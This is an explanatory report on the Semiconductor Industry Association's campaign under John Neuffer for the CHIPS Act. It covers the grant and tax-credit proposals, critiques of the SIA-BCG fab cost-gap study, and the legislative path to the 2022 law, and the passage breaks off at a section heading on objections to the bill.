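# John Neuffer and the Semiconductor Industry Association's campaign for the CHIPS Act, 2020 to 2022

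## Who is John Neuffer, and what did the chip industry ask for in 2020?

John Neuffer was president and chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the Washington trade group for most of the US chip industry, from 2015 until September 2026. In the spring of 2020, SIA began asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars to build chip factories in the United States and pay for chip research. Congress agreed in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. SIA lists that law and a later expansion of it first among its achievements under Neuffer in the announcement that became I-Connect007's *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO* (2026).

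Neuffer came to the chip industry from trade policy. According to the biography he supplied for the Milken Institute's *John Neuffer* page, he spent nine years in Tokyo as a political analyst at the Mitsui Kaijyo Research Institute. He then spent more than seven years at the Office of the US Trade Representative, working first on Japan and then on the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Just before joining SIA, he ran global policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group. SIA announced his retirement on January 28, 2026, according to Circuits Assembly's *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO* (2026). In August, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2026) named Michael Robbins, then head of the trade group for drones and robotics, to succeed him on October 1.

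### Who makes chips, and who gains from a factory subsidy

SIA's members made up 95% of the US chip industry by revenue in mid-2020 and 99% by 2026. Some, such as Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments, design chips and make them in their own fabs, which are factories that etch circuits onto thin slices of silicon called wafers. Others, such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom, are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay a foundry, a fab that works to other firms' designs, to make them. The largest foundry company is TSMC, in Taiwan. In 2018, US firms took 62% of the world's fabless revenue but only 10% of its foundry revenue, while Taiwanese firms took 73% of foundry revenue, according to *Semiconductors* (Platzer, Sargent and Sutter, 2020), a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

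A subsidy for US fabs does not help every member of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) equally. A new fab costs at least $7 billion and perhaps as much as $20 billion, and a grant toward one goes directly to a company like Intel or Micron. Nvidia and Qualcomm gain only indirectly, if a foundry builds in the United States and offers them a second place to buy from at an acceptable price. Both kinds of company have seats on SIA's board. When Congress later considered a tax credit for chip factories, SIA asked for it to cover chip design too, a position it set out in I-Connect007's *CEOs Call on Congress to Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Research, Design, Manufacturing*.

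### A smaller share of a bigger total

The campaign's complaint was that the US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. I-Connect007's *SIA, Oxford Economics Analyze Semiconductor Workforce in the United States* attributes both figures to a study that SIA published with Boston Consulting Group in September 2020. Other estimates are similar. Platzer and colleagues give around 40% for 1990 and 11% for 2019, and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* gives about 37% for 1990 and 10% for 2022.

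The US share of global chipmaking capacity fell even though US capacity kept growing. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's June 2020 white paper, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Industrial Base*, US capacity on 300-millimeter wafers, the largest in full production, grew 2.2% a year between 2013 and 2020. China's grew 15.7% a year, South Korea's 11.3%, Singapore's 10% and Taiwan's 6.5%. At those rates, US capacity grew about 16% over seven years, while China's nearly tripled.

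SIA attributed the differences in growth to subsidies. The white paper's chart lists what each country's national government offers (grants, free land, tax breaks) below the country's growth rate, and the US entry reads "None". The chart is suggestive but weak evidence, because a comparison of five countries can't separate the effect of subsidies from the effects of other differences between them. China, for example, accounts for 60% of world demand for chips, mostly because so many consumer electronics are made there. The capacity measure is also crude because, as Platzer and colleagues point out, it counts a wafer of old-generation memory chips the same as a wafer of the most advanced processors.

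### The $37 billion draft

On May 31, 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that SIA had drafted a request for $37 billion. ETCentric's *Semiconductor Trade Group Seeks Major Federal Investment* summarizes the breakdown:

- $15 billion in block grants to states, for incentives to chip manufacturers
- $5 billion for a new factory, to be run with a private company
- $17 billion for research: $7 billion for applied work, and $5 billion each for basic science and a new technology center

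Intel's chief executive, Bob Swan, had already proposed that Intel build and operate such a factory with the Pentagon. Neuffer told the Journal that the plan "has a big number, but the cost of inaction would be far bigger". He said the economy, national security and leadership in critical technologies were at stake. Some critics thought the plan would help only the big companies. SEMI, the trade group for the companies that make chipmaking equipment, had spent months pushing instead for a tax credit on purchases of machinery.

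The timing helped the industry's request. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry think tank, said in the same story that tension with China had "moved the dynamic toward accepting a national industrial strategy" (ITIF, *Semiconductor Industry to Lobby for Billions to Boost U.S. Manufacturing*, 2020).

### The research case and the $16.50

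Nearly half of the money in the draft was for research. To support this request, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) had *Sparking Innovation*, published in June 2020, in which the consultancy Nathan Associates estimated that each dollar of federal spending on chip research had raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by $16.50. According to SIA, the federal government budgeted $1.7 billion for chip research in 2019, while private companies spent nearly $40 billion.

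The supposed mechanism runs through those companies. Federal money pays for basic research, firms build on the results and raise their own research budgets, chips improve, and the industries that use chips produce more. Nathan Associates estimated two links in this chain from past data, and the study's appendices give the results:

1. A 1% rise in federal chip research went with a 0.424% rise in private chip research five years later, after allowing for chip sales, unemployment, corporate taxes and an index of the industry's purchases.
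2. A 1% rise in private chip research went with a 0.501% rise in the value added of the computer and electronics industry, meaning its contribution to GDP.

Multiplying the two figures implies that 1% more federal research is associated with about 0.21% more output from that industry. The appendices don't show how Nathan Associates got from there to $16.50, but the following calculation gives the same figure and may be the one it used. The industry's value added was $281 billion in 2018, so 0.21% is about $600 million, and the study's allowance for suppliers adds roughly a quarter, bringing the total to $743 million. If federal spending grew 5% a year to reach the study's wider total of $6 billion in 2019, then 1% of spending in 2013, five years before the 2018 output, was about $45 million. Dividing $743 million by $45 million gives about 16.5.

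The estimate is fragile regardless of how the last step was done. Each regression has only 17 observations. Nathan Associates had federal budget data back to 2003 and extrapolated the earlier years, and the date ranges of the variables imply that seven of the 17 federal figures in the first regression are extrapolations. Federal and private research spending also both rose over the period, and two rising series tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other. In the second regression, higher capital spending by chip companies went with lower value added, which is an awkward result for a campaign about factories. Nathan Associates called its figures conservative because they leave out gains in other industries that use chips, such as transport and health care. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but it doesn't help show causation.

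The comparison also depends on what counts as chip research. About $840 million of the $1.7 billion is for the Department of Energy's scientific computing program, including its supercomputer centers. The study counts another $4.3 billion as "related" research, which includes National Science Foundation budgets for physics, chemistry and mathematics. Including that money, private companies spent about seven times as much as the government, compared with 23 times in the study's headline comparison.

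The study proposed tripling the core budget and doubling the related one by 2024. This would cost an extra $15.6 billion over five years and, by the same method, add $161 billion to GDP by 2029, or about $10 for each extra dollar spent. SIA kept using both numbers. The $161 billion appears again in AECCafe's *Semiconductor Industry Announces Research and Funding Priorities to Sustain U.S. Leadership*, alongside a request for $3.4 billion more a year.

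### Two bills and a letter

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the first bill, the CHIPS for America Act, with three colleagues on June 10, 2020, ten days after the Journal's story. SIA welcomed it the same day in *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020), and a House version followed. The act had three main parts.

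The bill included a $10 billion grant program for new factories. Peterson (2020), in *Lawmakers Propose Multibillion Dollar Semiconductor R&D Push*, explains that the money would come from tariff proceeds, through a trust fund, and would match what states and cities offered. The bill also included a refundable investment tax credit, which a company would receive in full even if it owed less than that in tax. Ripon Advance's *McCaul aims to 'supercharge' U.S. semiconductor manufacturing industry* puts the credit at 40% of spending on factories and equipment through 2024, then 30%, then 20%, ending in 2027. (Platzer and colleagues describe a steeper drop, to 10% in 2025 and 2026.) The rest was about $15 billion for research, including $3 billion for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and agencies would develop prototypes together, and $5 billion for an institute on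 packaging, the stage at which finished chips get their casings and connections. The equipment makers now had their credit in the bill, and SEMI (2020) backed it two days later.

The rival American Foundries Act, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, looked more like SIA's draft. According to SIA's statement in Semiconductor Digest (2020), the bill included $15 billion in factory grants and $5 billion for fabs serving defense, intelligence and critical infrastructure, the same two amounts as in May. But it offered only $5 billion for research, and the provisions that Platzer and colleagues list include no tax credit. It would also have barred money for companies controlled by the Chinese government. SIA endorsed both bills.

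On July 24, Neuffer wrote to the four party leaders in Congress, asking them to put chip money into the next pandemic relief bill. The letter, Neuffer (2020), combines the tax credit from one bill with the larger grant program from the other, which were the parts SIA liked best.

| Proposal | Factory grants | Joint or secure fabs | Research | Tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA draft, May | $15 billion | $5 billion | $17 billion | none listed |
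| CHIPS for America Act, June | $10 billion | none | about $15 billion | refundable, 40% at first |
| American Foundries Act, June–July | $15 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | none listed |
| Neuffer's letter, July | $15 billion | none | $15 billion over 10 years | refundable, no rate given |

### Cost arguments and security arguments

Neuffer gave much the same reasons throughout the summer. One was a claim about cost, that foreign governments subsidize fabs and the United States does not. According to SIA's white paper, incentives abroad can exceed 40% of the cost of building and running a fab. Anyone with the figures can check this, and SIA tried to supply them in its September study with Boston Consulting Group.

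On the separate question of national security, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the Senate in October that reliance on foreign chipmakers exposed the military to embargoes, theft of designs and tampering. Those risks are serious, but the military buys less than 1% of the world's chips. Taken alone, they are a reason to build a few secure fabs, roughly the $5 billion item in the May draft, but hardly a reason to give commercial manufacturers $15 billion in grants.

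The case depends more on the supply-chain argument. The best evidence for that argument is the concentration of production, not the 12% share. Platzer and colleagues quote a 2019 report for the US Air Force which expected close to 90% of high-volume, leading-edge production to be in Taiwan, China and South Korea soon. A war or trade embargo there would hurt civilian buyers as much as the Pentagon. It is harder to say how much domestic capacity would be enough insurance. SIA did not give a figure, though its white paper calls making everything at home "impractical".

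Neuffer also names artificial intelligence, quantum computing and 5G/6G networks as "must win" industries in his letter. This argument is partly economic and partly military, and it supports funding research more directly than funding factories. US companies already designed many of the leading chips for these uses and had them made in Asia. Factories in the US matter to that lead mainly if the companies might lose access to the Asian ones, which is the supply-chain argument again.

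The industry had political reasons to emphasize security. Opponents objected to industrial policy, especially subsidies for profitable companies. Platzer and colleagues observe that such objections have had less influence when the technology is central to defense.

### Programs without money

The first chip provisions to become law were in a defense bill, the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which was enacted on January 1, 2021. Both chambers had put parts of the two bills into their drafts of the act. The House draft included factory grants of up to $3 billion each, the technology center, and a fund for work with allies on secure supply chains, and the Senate's was similar. According to Sutter and Sargent's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* (2023), the act's chip title authorized research and an incentive program for building and equipping fabs.

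The enacted NDAA included neither the tax credit nor the plan to pay for grants out of tariffs. Platzer and colleagues list no tax credit in either chamber's draft, and the Senate bill that contained it never got past the Finance Committee, according to LegiScan's *CHIPS for America Act* (2020). The credit returned in 2021 as a separate bill, the FABS Act. The NDAA authorized the programs, but Congress had to fund them through a separate appropriation and had not yet done so. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Industry Applauds NDAA Enactment, Urges Full Funding for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2021), Neuffer that day thanked the sponsors and asked Washington to put the provisions into action "by fully funding them".

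## How did SIA and BCG measure the cost gap, and how sound is the estimate?

SIA published its estimate of the cost gap on September 16, 2020, while Congress was still considering the summer's chip proposals. *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas et al., 2020) found that a new fab costs 25% to 50% more to build and run for ten years in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or China. It attributed 40% to 70% of the difference to government incentives. Antonio Varas and Raj Varadarajan were partners at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Their two co-authors, Jimmy Goodrich and Falan Yinug, worked for SIA, which was asking for the subsidies.

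### The ten-year cost of a fab

The SIA-BCG study compares countries by "ten-year cost of ownership". This is what a company spends on land, buildings and equipment, plus ten years of running costs (wages, power, materials, taxes), minus what governments contribute. Varas and colleagues calculated this cost for three model fabs, representing the kinds companies would build in the 2020s. The nanometer figures below are names for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

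| | Advanced logic | Advanced memory | Advanced analog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | processors for phones, AI systems and supercomputers | flash storage | power electronics for cars and aircraft |
| Technology | 5 nanometers | 20 nanometers, 128 layers | 65 nanometers |
| Wafers per month | 35,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Employees | about 3,000 | about 6,000 | about 3,000 |
| Upfront investment | about $20 billion | about $20 billion | about $5 billion |
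| Ten years of running costs | about $10 billion | about $18 billion | about $8 billion |

The last step of the formula, subtracting incentives, makes a big difference. Varas and colleagues estimate that incentives cover 25% to 30% of a fab's cost in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, 30% to 40% in China, and 10% to 15% in the United States, where they come mostly from state and local governments.

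Labor and utilities explain another 15% to 40% of the gap. Labor for building and running a fab costs 40% more in the US than in Taiwan and Singapore, and up to twice as much as in China. Utilities matter less, though they can cost nearly 25% more in the US than in China. The remaining 15% to 20% comes from capital costs, mainly construction. Equipment makes up about half of the upfront cost but adds little to the gap, because a few specialized companies sell it worldwide at similar prices.

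For example, if an advanced logic fab costs 100 in the US, it costs 78 in Taiwan, so the US fab costs about 28% more. If incentives account for 70% of that 22-point gap, a federal subsidy that offset only that part would lower the US cost to about 85, which is still 8% above Taiwan's. If incentives account for 40%, the subsidy would lower the US cost only to about 91, which is 17% above Taiwan's.

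The size of the gap also depends on the country. The 50% figure is for China, where the best terms often require a company to share technology. The gap is 25% to 30% for Taiwan and Singapore, and a fab in Japan or Germany costs about as much as one in the United States. The Japanese result fits the argument about incentives, since Japan's incentives cover only about 15% of a fab's cost.

### From a cost gap to a number of fabs

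To turn the cost gap into a forecast, Varas and colleagues first estimated that the capacity the world needed would rise 56% between 2020 and 2030. Companies had already started or announced about half of the addition by June 2020, and only 6% of that half was in the United States. The model ranks countries by the cost of each type of fab and uses the ranking to forecast where the other half will go.

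The key assumption is that the United States becomes attractive once its cost is within 5% to 10% of the cost in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Varas and colleagues allowed this gap because they thought companies would pay somewhat more for American engineers, strong protection of their designs, and locations near their existing US plants. Political tension in Asia also gave companies a reason to spread out their factories.

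The table shows the results with no new federal program and with programs of two sizes. The capital spending figures come from *Turning the Tide for Semiconductor Manufacturing in the U.S.* (2020), SIA's handout on the study.

| Federal program | US share of open capacity | New US fabs by 2030 | US share of world capacity in 2030 | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 9 | about 10% | $69 billion |
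| $20 billion | 14% | 14 | about 12% | $174 billion |
| $50 billion | 24% | 19 | 13% to 14% | $279 billion |

Varas and colleagues also estimated that the 19 fabs would create about 70,000 direct jobs.

By the study's figures, winning a quarter of the open capacity would raise the US share of the world total only from 12% to 13%. In 2020 the world's fabs could process 19 million wafers a month, of which the US had about 2.3 million. With a $50 billion program, the US would get 6% of the 5.4 million in new monthly capacity already planned and 24% of the 5.4 million still open, or about 1.6 million in all. It would then have 3.9 million out of nearly 30 million.

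In *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hunt (2022) calls this increase "modest" because it adds only one or two percentage points to the 2020 share. The increase is three or four points when measured against the 10% that Varas and colleagues expected without a program. The returns fall as the program grows. The first $20 billion brings five extra fabs, at $4 billion each, and the next $30 billion brings five more, at $6 billion each.

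### What the forecast assumes

Those prices per fab depend on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the money goes only to fabs that companies would not otherwise have built in the United States. Officials can't easily tell which fabs those are, because a company that has already settled on Arizona has an incentive to say it is still considering Taiwan.

If the government spread $50 billion over all 19 fabs, each would get about $2.6 billion, which is probably too little for the most expensive kind. By the study's figures, the model logic fab costs about $26 billion over ten years in the United States after existing incentives, so bringing it within 5% to 10% of Taiwan's cost would take roughly $3.7 billion to $4.7 billion. Hunt gives a similar figure, $3 billion to $5 billion for a leading-edge fab. Varas and colleagues suggest the government might limit the money to certain types of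 advanced fab. That would help with grants, but a general tax credit, which SIA also wanted, would go to every company that builds a fab.

The jobs figure has the same problem. Companies would have built nine of the 19 fabs anyway, so the program's own contribution is closer to 37,000 jobs, at about $1.35 million of federal money each. Jobs were a prominent part of the case made for the program, though not its only purpose.

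The 5%-to-10% threshold is a judgment, and the evidence for it is thin. It depends on the United States having strengths other than cost, and the chart comparing countries on those strengths uses ratings from six respondents to a survey of SIA members. Chip manufacturers are the right people to ask because they decide where fabs go, but they would also receive the grants. Six sets of ratings also can't show how much extra a company would pay for American engineers. Varas and colleagues don't test the threshold against past decisions about where to build. If companies insisted on equal costs, the model logic fab would need about $5.7 billion.

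The 19 fabs projected under a $50 billion program are standard fabs, each producing 75,000 wafers a month. The United States also built 19 fabs between 2010 and 2020, but they averaged only about 40,000 wafers a month, equivalent to about ten standard fabs. The adjustment for size is reasonable, and without it the program would seem to produce no more fabs than were built in the previous decade.

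A more serious omission from the cost formula is the revenue a company loses when a fab opens late. In a Brookings Institution paper, *A Semiconductor Strategy for the United States*, Thomas (2022) estimates that building a US fab and bringing it up to full production takes up to a year longer than in Asia, and expects the delay to cost companies billions. McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, finds that fabs in Taiwan and China usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, while US and European fabs typically take 24 months.

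Thomas objects to the whole method of measuring foreign subsidies and matching them, arguing that "benchmarking is not a strategy". Thomas also believes the United States lacked the engineers to run the planned fabs and needed faster permits and more skilled immigration. Thomas would have put the grant money into a government investment fund alongside private investors. Varas and colleagues mention training and research as areas where government support could help, but their forecast includes neither.

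### Other estimates of the gap

Estimates of the cost gap between the United States and Taiwan range from 7% to 50%, partly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from Scotten Jones, who builds cost models of chip factories (fabs). In *TSMC Arizona Fab Cost Revisited*, Jones (2021) examined a chipmaker's accounts line by line to see which costs vary between countries, and found that a wafer would cost TSMC 7% more to make in Arizona than in a Taiwanese fab of the same size. TSMC planned a smaller fab in Arizona, for 20,000 wafers a month instead of 80,000, which adds another 10 percentage points.

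Neither of Jones's figures includes incentives, so the fair comparison is with the SIA-BCG gap excluding incentives, which is 8% to 17%. On that basis, the two estimates are fairly close.

The real disagreement is over what Taiwan gives its chipmakers. Varas and colleagues put it at 25% to 30% of a fab's cost. To the best of Jones's knowledge, Taiwan offered no capital grants and no cheap loans, and had ended its tax rebates for investment in fabs. Jones also compared effective tax rates from 2018 to 2020 and got averages of 11.5% for TSMC and 13.1% for Intel, which is a small difference. If this is right, there was little Taiwanese subsidy for the United States to match. (Jones accepts that China and Israel have offered large incentives.)

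Jones's check is rough, because tax rates reflect a lot of financial engineering and would not show the value of the land, power and water that Taiwan provides in its science parks. But Varas and colleagues give only "BCG analysis" as the source for their table of incentives, so outsiders can't check the Taiwanese figure. Hunt, who supported federal subsidies, also wanted more research and transparency on what East Asian democracies give their chipmakers. The McKinsey Global Institute leaves incentives out of its main comparison because they are hard to measure and can vary tenfold within one country.

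A newer estimate, from TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), puts TSMC's cost per wafer less than 10% higher in Arizona than in Taiwan. It comes from the model that Jones developed, so it is an update, not independent confirmation. According to TechInsights' *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump’s Tariff Day impact*, tariffs on imported equipment and materials could push the gap close to 25%.

One reason these estimates are low is that TechInsights puts labor at under 2% of a wafer's cost. That share looks too low for the SIA-BCG logic fab. If each of its 3,000 employees cost $100,000 a year, labor would come to $3 billion over ten years, a tenth of the total before incentives. McKinsey Global Institute compared fabs for older, 28-nanometer chips and attributed about half of the US-Taiwan gap before incentives to labor, and another 30% to 40% to construction. Power, however, is 40% cheaper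 in the United States than in Taiwan, and also cheaper than in China, although Varas and colleagues count utilities as an American disadvantage.

Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, gave a much higher figure in a 2022 podcast interview for Brookings and CSIS, *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* TSMC had run a plant in the Pacific Northwest for about 25 years, and Chang said the same product cost about 50% more there than in Taiwan. He blamed a lack of manufacturing talent. He thought tens of billions of dollars in subsidies would not be enough and that the effort would be "a very expensive exercise in futility" unless there was a war over Taiwan. In that case, he said, the United States would have more than chips to worry about.

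Chang had direct experience of the problem. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that the plant's profit margins stayed 20% to 25% lower than in Taiwan on identical products. But the plant was older and smaller than the one in Arizona, so its costs are a weak guide to a modern fab's. Macau Daily Times later reported that TSMC's estimate for Arizona was also about 50%, though a company seeking subsidies has some reason to quote a high number.

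Neither extreme helps SIA's case. A fab in the United States needs little help to compete with one in Taiwan if Jones is right. But if Chang is right, the model logic fab would need $7 billion to $8 billion to come within 5% to 10% of Taiwan's cost, so a $50 billion program would bring far fewer fabs than SIA promised.

### How the campaign used the numbers

The short versions of the study left out several of its qualifications. The press release, SIA's *Study Finds Federal Incentives for Domestic Semiconductor Manufacturing Would Strengthen America's Chip* (2020), credits federal incentives with as many as 19 fabs and 70,000 jobs, but doesn't mention the nine fabs that Varas and colleagues expected without new incentives. It describes the 19 as a 27% increase over the country's 70 commercial fabs, which compares a count of standard-size fabs with a count of actual ones. SIA's handout puts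 the US share of open capacity under the $50 billion program at 41% rather than 24% because it excludes China, though it labels the figure as doing so.

In *Pass the CHIPS Act to seize America’s big semiconductor opportunity* (The Hill, 2022), Neuffer wrote that the US share of chipmaking had fallen "mostly because" other countries offered incentives and the United States did not. The SIA-BCG study can't establish that, because it compares costs around 2020 and the decline took 30 years. Varas and colleagues make a weaker claim, calling government policy "a major factor" in Asia's growth, alongside the rise of fabless companies and the advantages of building where other fabs already are.

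In a letter to the Columbus Dispatch earlier the same month, Neuffer wrote that US fabs cost 25% to 50% more "due primarily to the incentives global competitors offer". This is true at the upper end of the study's range for the share of the gap due to incentives, but at the lower end, 60% of the gap comes from other causes, such as wages and construction. He also compared US fabs with those "overseas", although Germany and Japan were about as expensive as the United States.

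In May 2021 another advocacy group, a coalition of chipmakers and their customers, told Congress that US fabs cost 20% to 40% more (Lazzaro, 2021, *Tech coalition pushes Congress to fund US semiconductor production*). It attributed the whole difference to foreign subsidies. If that were right, the United States could close the gap by matching them, but under the SIA-BCG figures a US logic fab would still be 8% to 17% more expensive than a Taiwanese one.

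### How much domestic capacity is enough?

SIA and BCG published a second study, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, in April 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. It estimated that making every region fully self-sufficient in chips would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. It also found more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region holds over 65% of the world market, so an earthquake or war there could cut off supplies.

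Together these findings support paying for some domestic capacity as insurance and weigh against treating a higher US share as a goal in itself. SIA's 2020 white paper did not specify how much capacity would be enough. In the two-page summary of the new study, SIA proposed a "minimum viable capacity" to meet US needs in critical applications such as defense, aerospace and infrastructure, and said a $50 billion program would provide it. This was the same amount as in the larger 2020 scenario, but with a narrower aim.

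The second study also made the danger look starker by placing all of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometers in Taiwan (92%) and South Korea (8%). Seven months earlier, Varas and colleagues had given the United States 28% of capacity at "10 nanometers or below". The two figures are compatible because the newer one excludes the 10-nanometer generation. Which one is more useful depends on whether a buyer needs the latest chips or could use the previous generation.

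Hunt calculated what $37 billion in grants could buy. About $23 billion would pay for four leading-edge logic fabs, enough to meet all US demand for such chips until about 2027. Another $5 billion to $10 billion would pay for one large fab making DRAM, the working memory in computers, and any money left over would go to fabs for older logic chips. Hunt would give two of the four leading-edge fabs to TSMC and one each to Intel and Samsung, because in a shortage one company's fabs can't quickly start making another company's chips.

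## How did the grants and the tax credit become law?

At the start of 2021, the chip programs existed in law but had no money. Congress funded them 19 months later, in a package that also included the tax credit dropped from the defense bill. The Senate approved the money in June 2021, and most of the delay came from its dispute with the House over parts of the bill that had little to do with chips.

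### The shortage and the coalition

Chips ran short around the world in 2021, and carmakers had to cut production. In May, an analyst quoted by Lazzaro compared the scarcity of new trucks to that of toilet paper a year earlier. By then, President Biden had asked Congress for $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research, which SEMI (2021) welcomed on April 1. The amount matched the larger scenario in the SIA-BCG study, but Biden's figure also had to cover research.

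On May 11, SIA's members and some of their biggest customers formed the Semiconductors in America Coalition to lobby for the same $50 billion. The launch announcement in Semiconductor Digest lists Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, General Electric and Verizon among the customers, but no carmakers. These customers were useful allies because they weren't asking for fab grants, though they would gain from a safer supply of chips.

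In its first letter to Congress, the coalition asked the government to pay for capacity that would help later and to stay out of the shortage itself, which it said the industry was already correcting. This was realistic, since a US fab typically takes about two years to start production.

Lawmakers put more emphasis on the chip shortage. In the final Senate debate (Congressional Record, 2022), Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said a lack of chips had twice idled a General Motors plant in his state that year. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, said the shortage had cost the US economy $240 billion in 2021.

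### One Senate vote and a long wait

The Senate passed the US Innovation and Competition Act on June 8, 2021, by 68 votes to 32. The bill included about $200 billion for competing with China in technology, of which $52 billion was for chips. *The CHIPS for America Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main parts of the chip funding as $39 billion for building plants and $11.2 billion for research and development. Officials said the money could lead to seven to ten new plants. Nineteen Republicans voted for the bill (Kragie, 2021, *Senate Passes Massive Tech, Trade Bill Aimed At China*). Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who had wanted the government to receive shares in the companies it paid, was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against it.

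House members wanted to write their own bill, Zengerle reported that November in *China bill including much-needed chips funding stalled in U.S. Congress* (2021). Some House Democrats also disliked the Senate's plans for federal research. Senate leaders tried and failed to attach the bill to the annual defense act, which had carried the authorization a year earlier. The House passed its version on February 4, 2022, by 222 votes to 210, according to SEMI's *House Passes CHIPS Funding; Conference with Senate Last Remaining Legislative Hurdle* (2022). It contained the same $52 billion for chips as the Senate's bill, so the two chambers already agreed on that funding when they negotiated the rest.

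Neuffer spent much of this period endorsing appeals by others. On February 2, in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Echoes Call for Swift Enactment of Competitiveness Legislation* (2022), he backed a letter from defense and intelligence leaders. Later in the year he backed one from 123 chief executives and other senior executives in technology, telecoms, defense and manufacturing. In a statement on the second letter in Semiconductor Digest, he said federal investment would create "hundreds of thousands of high-paying American jobs". The SIA-BCG study had forecast about 70,000 direct jobs, so the larger figure presumably includes jobs in construction, at suppliers and elsewhere in the economy.

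Individual companies also put pressure on Congress by linking their investment plans to the bill. Intel postponed a groundbreaking ceremony at its planned site in Ohio and blamed the delay in Congress, according to Newsfile. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries said the funding would affect how fast it expanded in New York. In July, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, went on television and told members of Congress not to go home for the August recess before passing the bill, suggesting that the investment might otherwise go to Europe or Asia.

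*U.S. chip industry split over CHIPS act benefits to Intel* (Nellis, 2022) reported on July 18 that Democratic leaders had separated the chip measures from the larger bill.

### How the tax credit changed

The tax credit moved through Congress separately from the grants. Three Democratic and three Republican senators introduced the FABS Act on June 17, 2021, nine days after the Senate's vote on the grants. It offered companies 25% of what they invested in chip factories and the equipment for them, and also covered factories that make chipmaking equipment. As with the credit proposed in 2020, companies could take it as cash if they owed too little tax to use it in full. This matters because a company may spend billions of dollars on a chip factory years before it earns a taxable profit there.

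Congress considered three versions before it enacted a fourth. All of them allowed cash payment.

| Version | Rate for factories | Chip design | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, June 2021 | 25% | not covered | none |
| Reconciliation package, fall 2021 | 5%, or 25% if the company met wage and apprenticeship rules | not covered | construction begins by end of 2025 |
| House bill, March 2022 | 25% | 25% of qualifying spending | end of 2032 |
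| Section 48D credit, August 2022 | 25% | not covered | construction begins by end of 2026 |

The reconciliation package was a large Democratic spending and tax bill that could pass the Senate without Republican votes. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Commends Inclusion of Modified FABS Act in Reconciliation Package* (2021), Neuffer welcomed the credit but asked Congress to expand it and later extend it to chip design. The package stalled in the Senate.

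The U.S. House of Representatives' *Facilitating American-Built Semiconductors Act* (2022) would have included chip design in the tax credit, as SIA wanted. It covered research on a chip at least one generation ahead of a company's most advanced product on the market, so Nvidia or Qualcomm could have claimed the credit for work they were already doing in the United States.

A design credit would also have been expensive. US chip companies spent nearly $40 billion on research in 2019, so if half of that had qualified, the credit would have cost about $5 billion a year. Congress may have left it out partly for that reason and partly because the campaign's main complaint was about factories.

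The official cost estimate still more than doubled between the reconciliation package and the final law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supporting Semiconductor Fabrication with an Investment Tax Credit (ITC)* (2022) gives $10.2 billion over ten years for the earlier version, and the estimate for the enacted credit was $24.3 billion. At a rate of 25%, those figures imply about $41 billion and $97 billion of qualifying investment. The later deadline and the absence of wage rules probably explain part of the increase. Companies had also expanded their plans, with Samsung announcing a $17 billion factory in Texas and Intel a $20 billion site in Ohio.

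### Why SIA wanted both

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) called the grants and the credit "complementary" because they work differently. Congress fixes the total for grants, and Commerce Department officials choose who gets them. The officials can favor a type of chip the country lacks or refuse a company that doesn't need help. The credit has no fixed total, and any company whose investment meets the rules can claim it, so a company can budget for the credit before it decides where to build. In the association's *SIA Endorses FABS Act Introduced in House* (2022), Neuffer said both were necessary for "robust, predictable, and durable incentives".

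The model logic fab in the SIA-BCG study costs about $20 billion upfront. If all of that qualified, the credit would be $5 billion, or 17% of the fab's ten-year cost of about $30 billion. The model memory fab also costs $20 billion upfront but about $38 billion over ten years, so the same $5 billion would cover 13%.

On the SIA-BCG figures, the $5 billion credit alone would have been enough to attract a company to build the logic fab in the United States. Bringing the fab's cost close enough to Taiwan's would have taken $3.7 billion to $4.7 billion, and making the costs equal would have taken $5.7 billion, so adding a grant of more than about $700 million to the credit would have made the US fab the cheaper one. The case for paying both the credit and a grant is stronger if the true gap is wider than SIA and BCG estimated. If Morris Chang's figure of 50% is right, the fab would cost about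 $26 billion in the United States after existing incentives and about $17 billion in Taiwan, and the credit would close only a little more than half of that gap.

In May 2022 the Congressional Research Service (CRS) cited the Samsung and Intel projects as fabs that might earn the credit without needing it. At 25%, the two projects could earn more than $9 billion in credits if all their spending qualified. Some of that investment may have depended on the companies' expectation of federal help, so the full $9 billion can't be counted as waste. CRS also asked whether a company should receive a credit on the part of a fab that a federal grant had already paid for.

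### Objections to the bill

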